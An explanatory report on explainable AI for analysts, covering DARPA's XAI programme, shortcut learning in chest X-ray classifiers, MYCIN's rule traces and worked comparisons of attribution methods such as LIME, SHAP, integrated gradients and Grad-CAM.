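# Explaining machine-learning decisions to analysts: black boxes, explanation methods and common-sense reasoning

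## Why can an analyst not read the reasons for a decision off a deep network?

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the branch of computer science that tries to give people reasons for a machine-learning system's decisions. Many of the most accurate systems do not follow rules that anyone wrote. A developer supplies examples with the right answers, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the system's outputs fit those answers. The result is often a classifier, a model that assigns an input to one of several classes, usually with a score for each. In this report, an analyst is anyone who must judge, act on or answer for a machine's output without having built the machine. The analyst sees the score and the outcome, such as a flagged image or a rejected claim. The system is a black box to the analyst, who can see its inputs and outputs but not how it gets from one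 to the other, because the process is secret or too complex to follow.

An engineer can read every number inside a deep network, the kind of model behind most image classifiers, and still not know why it made a decision.

### The analyst's questions

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the American military, built a four-year programme around a user in this position. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) describes an intelligence analyst whose big-data system recommends activity for further investigation. She has to decide which recommendations to report as evidence and which to pursue. The algorithms often raise false alarms, and they suffer from concept drift, in which real-world patterns move away from those in the training data. She must also work out whether a flagged item supports or contradicts her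 own hypotheses. A label and a score give her little help with these judgements.

Gunning's (2016) slides for prospective bidders, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, list what a user such as an analyst wants to know: why the system did what it did, why it did not do something else, when it succeeds, when it fails, when to trust it, and how to correct an error. Only the first two questions concern the item the analyst is reviewing. The rest concern the system's behaviour over many cases, including cases nobody has seen yet, so even a perfect explanation of one decision would leave most of the list unanswered. In the slides' example, the system labels a scene as two trucks performing a loading activity. The analyst then receives reasons for and against the recommendation and chooses what to report.

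DARPA formulated its explainable AI programme in 2015, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021 (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021, *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*). Eleven teams built systems that paired a model with an interface for presenting explanations. A twelfth team, under the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, studied the psychology of explanation, and the Naval Research Laboratory acted as evaluator. The teams worked on data analytics, where the user sorts recommendations, and autonomy, where an operator decides which missions to hand to a machine such as a drone. DARPA foresaw three technical routes. A team could alter a deep network so that it learned more explainable features, use a type of model with a readable structure, or experiment on an unaltered model from outside and fit a simpler approximation to its behaviour.

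Gunning and Aha hold that explainability cannot be assessed automatically from the model and must be measured by an explanation's effect on its user. The programme's evaluation plan therefore covered the user's satisfaction, the accuracy of the user's mental picture of the system, performance on the task, and whether trust rose and fell appropriately. They also assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, with deep learning the most accurate and least explainable technique and decision trees the least accurate and most explainable. They call their well-known chart of this trade-off "notional", so it illustrates an assumption and is not based on measurements. By 2021 the programme's managers had become less sure of the trade-off, having seen some evidence that training a system to produce explanations can improve its performance.

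### What a deep network computes

A network does arithmetic, and each step is simple. An image classifier, for example, receives an image as a list of numbers, with one or more for the brightness of each pixel. A common image size is 224 by 224, or 50,176 pixels.

The first layer consists of units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight of its own, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes the sum through a nonlinear function:

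h = φ(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the incoming numbers, w₁ to wₙ the weights, b the constant and φ the nonlinear function. A popular choice for φ leaves positive sums as they are and turns negative ones into zero. Each layer after the first takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs, and there may be a hundred layers. Without the nonlinearity, the whole stack would reduce to one weighted sum, and the extra layers would add nothing. Convolutional networks, the usual type for images, do the same arithmetic but apply the same small set of weights to patch after patch of the picture.

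The last layer yields one raw score per class. A final formula, the softmax, turns the raw scores z into positive numbers that add up to one:

p(class k) = exp(z_k) / (sum of exp(z_j) over all classes j)

With two classes and raw scores of 3.0 and 0.4, the first class gets 20.09 / (20.09 + 1.49), or about 0.93. A figure like "truck, 0.93" comes only from this calculation. It sometimes behaves like a probability, but the formula does not guarantee that 93 out of 100 such pictures show trucks.

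The weights come from training. The procedure shows the network an example, measures how low a score it gave the right answer, works out how that error would change if each weight moved slightly, and adjusts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times over the whole collection of examples. The procedure rewards only agreement with the labels. It does not require a unit to stand for something a person would recognise, such as a wheel, which makes the network's reasons hard for an analyst to read.

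Suppose, for example, that earlier layers have detected whether a picture contains wheels and whether it contains a road, each as a 1 or a 0. Unit A then computes wheels + road, and unit B computes wheels − road + 1.

| Picture | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Wheels, no road | 1 | 2 |
| Road, no wheels | 1 | 0 |
| Wheels and road | 2 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 1 |

An analyst who sees a 1 in unit A cannot tell whether the picture shows a truck in a warehouse or an empty street. A 1 in unit B could mean a truck on a road or a picture with neither. The network has still lost no information, because the next layer can recover the wheels exactly by computing A + B − 1, which gives 2 when there are wheels and 0 when there are none. The two units represent "wheels" together, but each also carries part of "road". A real network may mix hundreds of units in uneven proportions, and the analyst has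 no list of the ideas to look for.

The full record of a network's computation is exact and complete, but it is not a list of reasons. A reason would be "because there are wheels and a raised loading platform", whereas the record consists of several million statements like "unit 211 had the value 0.37, which the next layer multiplied by −0.08". For *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a version of DenseNet-121, a network radiology researchers often use, with 6,963,081 adjustable numbers. They point out that good practice in medical statistics is to name every variable in a model and publish its coefficient, a level of transparency they call "fundamentally incompatible with deep learning". A doctor can learn a lot from the coefficients in a regression on age, smoking and blood pressure. The network's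 seven million coefficients could be published too, but a reader can interpret a coefficient only if they know what the number it multiplies represents.

Researchers who want to find ideas in a network therefore use a second tool. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), for example, trains another network, a sparse autoencoder, on the internal numbers that an X-ray model produces. The autoencoder re-describes those numbers as a combination of at most 64 features from a stock of 12,288. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated images of collapsed lungs from other images, and used a language model to judge whether each one marked real evidence of disease. Even after the autoencoder had separated the features, a person or another model still had to interpret each one.

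### Secrecy, training and scale

Jenna Burrell's 2016 paper *How the machine "thinks"* distinguishes three reasons people may find an algorithm opaque. The first is deliberate secrecy, when a company or state withholds its model to protect a product or to stop people gaming it. The second is the reader's lack of training, since most people affected by code cannot read it. The third is the scale and mathematical form of machine-learning systems, which can prevent even a skilled reader with every file from understanding them.

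*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* draws on Burrell to argue that a policy should address the particular source of opacity. A court can end secrecy by ordering disclosure, and a programming course or an expert on the analyst's side helps with lack of training. These remedies do little to explain the two units in the table above, which would puzzle the engineer who built them. *From Apophatic Interpretability to Accountable Explainability* (Herrera, Gama and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of opacity more generally, as a structural feature of complex models that can persist in deterministic, fully specified systems. Most of the cases that follow come from research teams that trained their own models and had full access to them, so the opacity comes from the models' scale and form. A secretive vendor's classifiers would be opaque through secrecy as well.

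### Right answers from the wrong cue

One might argue that an analyst doesn't need to know how a classifier reaches its decisions if it is right on 95 out of 100 new images. We test a thermometer by comparing it with a more accurate one, and a classifier could likewise be judged by its results.

The reply would hold if the test images resembled the ones the analyst will meet. But they usually come from the same collection as the training images, so a model can pass the test by using a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper bearing on the question. A stock example, repeated in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025), is a cow detector that has learned to detect grass. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) notes that the problem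 is also called spurious correlation, confounding and "Clever Hans" behaviour. Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do sums but was actually watching its questioner.

The best-documented medical example of this problem comes from Zech and colleagues. They gathered 158,323 chest X-rays from three American sources: the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a patient-care network in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks to detect pneumonia and measured success by AUC, the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen sick patient higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing yields 0.5 and perfect ranking yields 1. A model trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images together reached 0.931 on new images from those two sources, but 0.815 on the Indiana images.

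The drop alone could have many causes, but the model's other scores suggest that it was using the hospital as a clue. It scored 0.733 on the NIH images alone and 0.805 on the Mount Sinai images alone, both much lower than its score on the mixture. Pneumonia was on record for 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones. In a mixed test, many of the sick-healthy pairs therefore consist of a sick patient from Mount Sinai and a healthy one from the NIH, and a model can rank such a pair correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues tested how well this would work by ranking the cases by hospital alone, without using the images, and got an AUC of 0.861.

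Researchers trained a network to identify which hospital an image came from, and it was right on 99.95% of NIH images and 99.98% of Mount Sinai images. Part of the signal was a small metal token that technicians place at the edge of the image to mark left and right, in a style that varies from site to site. But the network did not need the token. When the researchers divided images into 49 regions, on average about 36 of them were each enough to identify the NIH as the source with at least 95% certainty.

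To test this suspicion, they drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. They held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals. A stronger shortcut raised the model's score in the usual test, on data from the same hospitals, but lowered it in Indiana. With equal rates at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 in the usual test and 0.732 in Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 in the usual test and 0.641 in Indiana.

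Zech and colleagues list several limitations of their study. The Indiana set contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so its figures have wide margins of error. Mount Sinai's labels counted any mention of possible pneumonia as positive, which inflates the rate there. Models trained on data from a single hospital did not do measurably worse in Indiana. But the main contrast in the experiment with shifted rates does not depend on any of this, and it is hard to explain except by the shortcut.

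In 2020 many groups announced networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such networks with similar data. The 408 positive images came from figures in scientific articles and various websites, while the 112,120 negative ones came from one NIH collection, so anything that distinguished the two sources also predicted the disease perfectly in this dataset. DeGrave and colleagues assembled a second dataset from hospitals in a single Spanish region, where they expected fewer such differences. Models trained on either dataset ranked new images from their own sources almost without error, with AUCs above 0.99, but their AUCs fell to between 0.70 and 0.76 on the other dataset.

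The researchers first tested two less troubling explanations. Simpler networks did no better, and counting patients as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 in their X-ray didn't help either. The researchers then looked for the cues the model was using, with methods that highlight influential regions of an image, and tested those cues by editing the images. When they swapped the left-right markers in one pair of X-rays, the model's odds of COVID-19 rose by a factor of about a million for the negative image and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the positive one. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and almost none changed the output as much. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image also raised the odds, because the positive images tended to show patients in that position.

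DeGrave and colleagues estimate that a minority of the networks' performance still came from real signs of disease. When they used another type of network to make negative images look positive, it clouded the lung fields, as a radiologist would expect, but also changed the markers and borders. They also warn that a test at a second hospital may not expose a shortcut, because a network can recognise some cues at both hospitals, such as the patient's sex or whether the X-ray beam came from the front or the back.

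A network trained to detect collapsed lungs can instead learn to find the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat the condition and that is easy to see on an X-ray. Because hospitals everywhere use chest drains, the model might pass tests everywhere. It would fail in the emergency department, where patients arrive with a collapsed lung that has not yet been diagnosed and no tube. Zech and colleagues described this danger in 2018, and *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* still uses it in 2026 as a realistic test case, on a public collection of 224,316 chest X-rays.

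False signals also appear in medical images other than chest X-rays. In *SpurBreast*, Won, De Neve and colleagues (2025) examined more than 100 features of patients, devices and imaging protocols in a set of breast MRI scans, and found two dominant false signals, the strength of the scanner's magnetic field and the orientation of the image. They built datasets around these two so that others could measure their effect; the work shows what a network could learn and does not report on a product in use. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) lists surgical pen marks on skin photographs among the known shortcuts, along with cues that people cannot see. *Beyond Classification*, a medical-imaging paper from 2026, still treats shortcuts as a critical failure mode in the field.

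Care with the data helps, but one has to know what to look for. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* examined four collections of COVID-19 X-rays for differences in sharpness and contrast that could give away the label. It found them in the collection compiled by computer scientists, but found neither in the three curated by medical professionals. In the Mount Sinai data, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency ones without a mistake, and the researchers learned why only when they went through images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and one of them stored its images with black and white reversed.

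An analyst cannot tell from an output of "pneumonia, 0.93" whether the network relied on the lung or on traces of the scanner in the image. The vendor's accuracy figure does not show this either.

### Rule traces, and why users wanted more

In the 1970s and 1980s, artificial intelligence programs called expert systems drew their conclusions by applying rules that human specialists had helped to write, and they could print the chain of rules behind any answer. The standard example is MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. When a doctor asked why it was requesting a piece of information, or how it had reached a conclusion, MYCIN gave the relevant rules in something close to English.

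This is much more than a deep network offers, and users still found it inadequate. Gunning and Aha say of the period that a summary of a system's inner workings is not a sufficient explanation. William Clancey showed why in a 1983 study of MYCIN, which Ontolog Forum's *Commonsense and Explanation (Preliminary Synthesis)* summarises. He found that rules that looked alike did different jobs. Some stated medical facts, while others steered the consultation. They rested on different kinds of justification, and even the order of the conditions within a rule reflected decisions by its author. The people who wrote the rules had used this knowledge but left it out of the program, so the program could not include it in an explanation.

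A program might have a rule that removes tetracycline from the list of drugs for children under eight. The trace records that the patient was six and that the rule applied. A doctor considering an exception needs to know that tetracycline discolours growing teeth, because she can't otherwise weigh stained teeth against a dangerous infection. The trace shows how the program reached its conclusion but not why, and it doesn't help her judge whether the rule was sensible.

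The MYCIN case illustrates the difference between two qualities of explanations that people often confuse. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation is true of what the model did. A rule trace is completely faithful because it is the computation itself. *Plausibility* is the degree to which an explanation seems reasonable to a person, whether or not it is faithful. With deep networks, the danger is the opposite of MYCIN's, that an explanation will be plausible but not faithful. Their decisions are usually given a *post-hoc explanation*, which a separate procedure produces after the decision. Suppose such a procedure highlights the lungs on an X-ray, but the network actually relied on the metal token. The radiologist accepts the explanation because she would have looked at the lungs herself. This false explanation does more harm than no explanation would have.

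MYCIN's rules lacked some specialist knowledge, such as the fact about teeth, and they also lacked *common-sense knowledge*. This is what nearly everyone knows about everyday things and seldom states, such as that toasters are usually in kitchens, that a person can sit on a park bench, and that cats are mammals. Ontolog Forum notes that children show it by the age of three to five. Programs of MYCIN's generation had none, and made errors that were obvious to any bystander. The lack also affects explanations. One vision system's explanation for moving forward during a stretch of driving was that there were no other cars in its lane. A person would say that the lane was clear, which a listener easily understands to mean that there were no fallen trees or roadworks either.

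Researchers have since tried to record such knowledge in large stores of facts that a machine can consult. This knowledge appeals to analysts because it doesn't require specialist training. In the hospital cases, for example, anyone can see that a metal token at the edge of an X-ray cannot give a patient pneumonia. But knowing this helps only once somebody has found out that the token influenced the decision.

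## What do feature attributions compute?

A feature attribution assigns each part of the input a number for how much it contributed to the model's output. For an X-ray classifier, the parts might be regions of the image. A radiologist who saw a large number on the corner with the metal token would have reason to suspect that the model was using the token as a shortcut. Attribution methods define contribution differently, so they can give different numbers for the same decision by the same model, even when every calculation is correct.

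A small invented example is enough to make this happen. A camera system watches a warehouse yard and computes an alert score from two features. Feature a is 1 at night and 0 by day, and feature b is 1 if a truck is present and 0 if not:

f(a,b) = 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6ab

| | No truck | Truck |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Night | 0.3 | 0.9 |

Tonight there is a truck in the yard and the score is 0.9. The analyst wants to know how much of that comes from the hour and how much from the truck. An empty yard by day scores 0.1, which leaves 0.8 to explain. Night alone adds 0.2. The other 0.6 appears only when it is night and a truck is present, and the formula does not determine how to divide it between them. If the formula were 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6b, all the methods worked through below would attribute 0.2 to night and 0.6 to the truck, measured against the empty yard by day. The methods differ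 only in how they divide the joint effect, and deep networks combine their inputs in much more complicated ways than this formula does.

### Removing a feature, or measuring a slope

The most direct method is to remove one feature and measure how far the score falls. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) did this with images in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, covering one portion at a time and recording the classifier's output. In the yard example, removing the truck would lower the score to 0.3, so the truck gets 0.6. Keeping the truck but changing night to day would lower it to 0.1, so night gets 0.8. These shares add up to 1.4, although there is only 0.8 to explain, because removing either feature also removes their joint effect, which the method therefore counts twice.

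If two features are each sufficient on their own, by contrast, removing either one changes nothing, so both get zero. In the pneumonia study, many regions of an X-ray could each reveal which hospital it came from, so covering one region at a time might make it seem that none of them mattered. The method requires no access to the model's internals, only one query for the original input and one for each feature.

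A gradient measures how fast the score changes when a feature changes very slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used gradients to make *saliency maps* of images. Close to a given image I₀, they approximate the class score S by a weighted sum of the pixels:

S(I) ≈ w·I + b, where w = ∂S/∂I at I₀

The map shows the absolute value of each pixel's w or, for a colour image, the largest absolute value among the three colour channels. The calculation is nearly the same as in training, except that the network's weights stay fixed and the pixels vary. A single backward pass gives the values for every pixel, so this method needs the least computation of the methods, but it requires access to the network's internals.

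In the yard, the slope for night is 0.2 + 0.6b and the slope for the truck is 0.6a, which come to 0.8 and 0.6 for tonight's case. They match the results of removing each feature because this score rises in a straight line when one feature changes alone. (The slope for b also supposes that there can be slightly more of a truck, which the arithmetic permits even if the yard does not.)

In most networks, the effect of changing an input depends on its current value. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of an output that rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so x gets no credit, even though setting x to 0 would reduce the output to 0. An image classifier's score for "truck" may also be flat once it is near its maximum, so that small changes to the truck don't affect it.

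### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour around one case. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. The procedure first divides the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of parts deleted or greyed out, and asks the model to score every copy. Finally it fits a weighted sum g to those scores, choosing the coefficients that minimise

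Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))², where g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₘzₘ

Here z is one altered copy, and zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it was removed. The factor π(z) = exp(−D²/σ²) gives less weight to copies at a greater distance D from the original, and σ sets how quickly the weight falls. The coefficients w₁ to wₘ are the explanation. LIME also limits the number of nonzero coefficients to keep the explanation short.

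LIME only queries the model, so an analyst can use it on a vendor's secret system if the vendor allows enough queries. Using 5,000 altered copies of the input, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. Explaining one image classification by Google's Inception network took about ten minutes.

The yard has only four possible inputs, so no sampling is necessary. If all four count equally, the best fit has a slope of 0.5 for night and 0.3 for the truck. But it predicts 0.75 for tonight's case instead of 0.9, and it is also off by 0.15 on each of the other three inputs. If the weight instead halves with each feature that differs from tonight's case, the slopes become 0.6 and 0.4, and the prediction rises to 0.83. As σ shrinks further, the slopes approach the gradient's values, 0.8 and 0.6. So the truck's slope can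 lie anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6, depending on σ, a setting the analyst may never have heard of.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge two limits on what LIME can express. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro", a list of patches cannot show this, because the colour is in every patch. If the model is highly nonlinear even near the case being explained, no weighted sum will approximate it well there. They suggest measuring how well the weighted sum matches the model and showing that figure to the user. In the yard example, the misses of 0.15 would be a sign that the two features interact.

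Because the copies are random, two runs of LIME on the same case can give different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the sampling as a source of uncertainty that users should not overlook. Running LIME several times and comparing the results is an easy precaution.

Even a rough fit, with inexact feature weights, can show that a classifier relies on a shortcut and is untrustworthy. One classifier in the original LIME paper sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "atheism" and was right on 94% of held-out messages. LIME's explanation for one message gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

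### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. When the rule is applied to a model, the features are the members and the score is the proceeds. One starts from a reference input, switches the features one at a time to their values in the case, and notes how much each switch changes the score. A feature's *Shapley value* is the average change it makes over all possible orders of switching.

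The yard has two orders. Starting from an empty yard by day, if night comes first it adds 0.2 and the truck then adds 0.6. If the truck comes first it adds nothing and night then adds 0.8. On average night gets 0.5 and the truck gets 0.3, and together they make up the whole 0.8. In general, for a model with M features,

φᵢ = Σ over S of [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] · [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where S runs over every set of the other features, |S| is the number of features in S, and v(S) is the score with only those in S switched on. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i.

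Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) method on this rule. They considered all explanations made up of a starting value plus one number per feature, and set three conditions. The total must equal the model's score, and an absent feature must get zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its number must not fall. Only Shapley values satisfy all three. This is a strong argument for the rule, but it assumes v is already defined. A model built for two features cannot score an input with just one, so someone has to decide what "absent" means, which the theorem does not settle.

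An exact calculation has to score every set of features. Two features have four sets and 20 features have more than a million, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, consider it generally infeasible beyond about 20. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP therefore scores a sample of the sets and fits a weighted sum, as LIME does. LIME's own weights are a rule of thumb and do not in general produce Shapley values. Kernel SHAP replaces them with

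π(z) = (M − 1) / [ C(M,k) · k · (M − k) ]

where k is the number of features present in z and C(M,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from M. The weight is infinite when all the features are present and when none are, which forces the fit through both of those scores exactly. In the yard the fit must give 0.1 for the reference and 0.9 for the case, and the best slopes under that constraint are again 0.5 and 0.3. The equally weighted fit arrived at these slopes too, without passing through 0.9, but with more than two features the two procedures generally disagree.

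Kernel SHAP needs only queries to the model. TreeSHAP works on models made of decision trees and uses the trees' structure to compute the values exactly. According to Sarpong and Commey, its running time grows with the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth, instead of doubling with each added feature.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues wanted a method with the gradient's low cost that would not fail on a plateau. *Integrated gradients* collects the slopes along a straight line from a reference input x′ to the actual input x, so it includes the stretch where the score was still rising:

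IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

With an empty yard by day as the reference, both features equal α at a fraction α of the way along the line. The slope for night at that point is 0.2 + 0.6α, which averages 0.5 over the whole line, and the slope for the truck is 0.6α, which averages 0.3. As with Shapley values, the attributions add up to the difference between the two scores. This property is called completeness, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) points out that it gives meaning to the size and sign of an attribution. An integrated gradient of 0.3 for the truck means that the truck contributes 0.3 to the score. A plain gradient of 0.6 can't be read as a contribution because it is a rate of change.

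In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. Each point requires one gradient calculation and therefore access to the model's internals. A highly nonlinear translation system needed 100 to 1,000 points. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the attributions add up to roughly the difference in scores, and to use more points if they don't.

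Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree in the yard example, but they can differ in other cases. With two features, the reference and the case are opposite corners of a rectangle. Shapley values average the two routes along the edges, while integrated gradients follows the diagonal. Suppose the score is the smaller of two features, x₁ and x₂, which go from (0, 0) to (1, 3). Along the diagonal, the smaller number is always x₁, so integrated gradients gives x₁ all the credit. Along the edges, the score rises only when the second feature changes, whichever feature that is, so Shapley values give each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer to the other.

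They are firmer about another requirement, that two networks with identical outputs for every input should get identical attributions. They built a pair of such networks for which DeepLIFT and layer-wise relevance propagation, two methods that pass shares back through the network layer by layer, gave different answers. Sarpong and Commey list the standard forms of both methods as meeting the requirement, but the worked counterexample is strong evidence against this.

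Their applications show how a developer can use attributions. In a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target, several atoms received exactly the same attribution although they were bonded to different neighbours. The researchers found a fault in the network's design that made it treat all atoms alike if they had the same type and the same kinds of bond. In a network that sorts questions by the kind of answer they call for, the researchers found that the name "charles" triggered the label "yes or no".

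### Compared with what, and averaged how?

So far the reference has been an empty yard by day. A guard on the night shift wants to know what has changed since ten minutes ago, when the yard was just as dark and there was no alarm. Her reference is (1,0), night without a truck, which scores 0.3. Shapley values and integrated gradients both give night 0, because it is the same in both situations, and give the truck the whole difference of 0.6. The main reason for the alarm is now the truck instead of the night, although the model, the input and the score have not changed.

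| Method | Compared with | Night | Truck | Access and cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing one feature | Tonight without that feature | 0.8 | 0.6 | Queries: one per feature, plus one |
| Gradient | Inputs very close to tonight's | 0.8 | 0.6 | Internals: one backward pass |
| LIME-style fit, equal weights | All four inputs | 0.5 | 0.3 | Queries: often thousands |
| LIME-style fit, weight halving per change | All four, nearer ones counting more | 0.6 | 0.4 | Queries: often thousands |
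| Shapley values | Day, no truck | 0.5 | 0.3 | Queries: 2ᴹ if exact, fewer with sampling |
| Integrated gradients | Day, no truck | 0.5 | 0.3 | Internals: 20 to 300 gradients |
| Either of the last two | Night, no truck | 0 | 0.6 | As above |
| Either of the last two | Day, truck | 0.8 | 0 | As above |

Every row is correct for a particular choice of comparison and averaging method. An analyst who reads "night: 0.5" in a report without knowing those choices can't tell whether the system would have stayed quiet by day, or whether the truck mattered more than the time of day. Sarpong and Commey work through a nearly identical example with the product of two features, and conclude that no attribution method is free of assumptions. They want researchers to report those assumptions along with the heat map or ranking, and offer a ten-item checklist for doing so.

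Attribution methods also disagree beyond toy examples. Krishna and colleagues, whose study Sarpong and Commey cite, compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Some of this disagreement must arise because the methods measure different things, so taking a vote among them would settle little, and a separate test is needed to find out which explanations are true of the model.

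The choice of reference can also hide pixels that the network relies on. For images, integrated gradients usually uses a completely black image as the reference. The formula multiplies each pixel's result by the pixel's distance from the reference, so a pixel that is black in the actual image, such as part of a black truck, always gets zero, however much the network relies on it. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a reference that scores near zero and contains no signal, and argue that a black image meets both conditions for object recognition. Others use a blurred copy of the image, the average of the training images, or many training images in turn, each of which gives "absent" a different meaning.

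For a rejected insurance claim, the reference might be the average claim or the average accepted claim. The claimant probably cares about the comparison with accepted claims, but the software may well have used the average of all claims.

### When features go together

SHAP usually compares a case with a dataset instead of a single reference, and fills in absent features with values from that dataset. This causes problems when features are correlated. Suppose the yard's records show trucks coming every night and never by day, so half the records are (0,0) and half are (1,1). The average score is 0.5, which leaves 0.4 to divide between the two features.

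By default, Kernel SHAP fills in absent features as though they were independent of the known ones. To score "night, truck unknown", it averages the model's outputs for night with a truck (0.9) and night without one (0.3), which gives 0.6. But the yard has always had a truck at night, so the 0.3 comes from an input that may never have appeared in the model's training data. This method attributes 0.25 to night and 0.15 to the truck.

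The alternative, conditional sampling, draws only on records that agree with the known features, so it never gives the model an impossible input. Every record from the night has a truck in it, so "night, truck unknown" scores 0.9. "Truck, hour unknown" also scores 0.9, and the two features get 0.2 each. The drawback is that a feature can get credit even when the model ignores it. The model 0.1 + 0.8a ignores trucks but gives the same scores in the two situations that occur, so the truck feature would still get 0.2.

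| Model | How SHAP fills in absent features | Night | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6ab | Independently | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.6ab | Conditionally | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 + 0.8a | Independently | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.1 + 0.8a | Conditionally | 0.2 | 0.2 |

Conditional sampling gives the truck an attribution of 0.2, even though the model never uses it, because a truck is a reliable sign of night. Independent sampling correctly gives it 0, but it queries the model about a yard that does not exist.

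Researchers disagree about which version to use. Sarpong and Commey report that Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum prefer the independent version for almost every purpose, arguing that the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, object that the independent version tests the model on inputs that never occur in the data and can produce implausibly large attributions. An analyst cannot tell from the name SHAP which version was used, because Lundberg and Lee define the values with conditional averages and then assume independence to make them easier to compute, and TreeSHAP offers both options.

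Which version to use depends on what the analyst wants to know. A radiologist who suspects that a network relies on the metal token should avoid the conditional version, because it could credit the token just for appearing alongside something else the network uses. The independent version would reflect only what the network does with the token, though it might test this on composite X-rays unlike any a hospital has produced.

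### Grad-CAM heat maps

The raw gradients of an image classifier tend to produce a speckled picture in which single pixels stand out for no visible reason. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked at a coarser level. The last convolutional layer of an image network produces a stack of small grids, or feature maps, and each grid records how strongly one learned pattern responds at each place in the picture. Grad-CAM estimates how much each grid matters to the class in question and adds the grids up accordingly:

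αₖ = average over all cells (i,j) of ∂y/∂Aₖ(i,j)

heat at cell (i,j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i,j))

Here y is the raw score of the class before the softmax, Aₖ is the k-th grid and αₖ is its weight. Suppose there are only two grids, one that responds to wheels and has a weight of 2 for "truck", and one that responds to leaves and has a weight of −1. Real grids seldom correspond so closely to a single word. A cell with 0.6 for wheels and 0.2 for leaves gets 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.2 = 1.0. A cell with no wheels and 0.8 for leaves gets −0.8, which the formula changes to 0. Software then enlarges the result to the size of the image and overlays it in colour.

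The method requires access to the internals of a convolutional network, and takes one forward pass and part of a backward pass. It also separates classes well. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the maps for "cat" and "dog" each cover the right animal, whereas two older gradient methods gave almost the same picture for both. Selvaraju and colleagues found that the maps looked much like those they got by covering parts of the image, but took a small fraction of the computation.

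The heat map is coarse: on the networks in the original paper, the grid is 14 by 14, so each cell corresponds to a 16-by-16-pixel block of a picture 224 pixels wide. Heat in the corner of an X-ray might come from the metal token or the shoulder next to it. The formula sets negative values to zero, so the map does not show evidence against the class, and a cold region may have counted heavily against it. The values also do not add up to the score, so half the heat being on a truck does not mean that the truck accounts for half the score. Finally, the map shows where the evidence is but not which property mattered, so heat on a truck could come from its wheels, its colour or its shadow.

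### Current use and improvements

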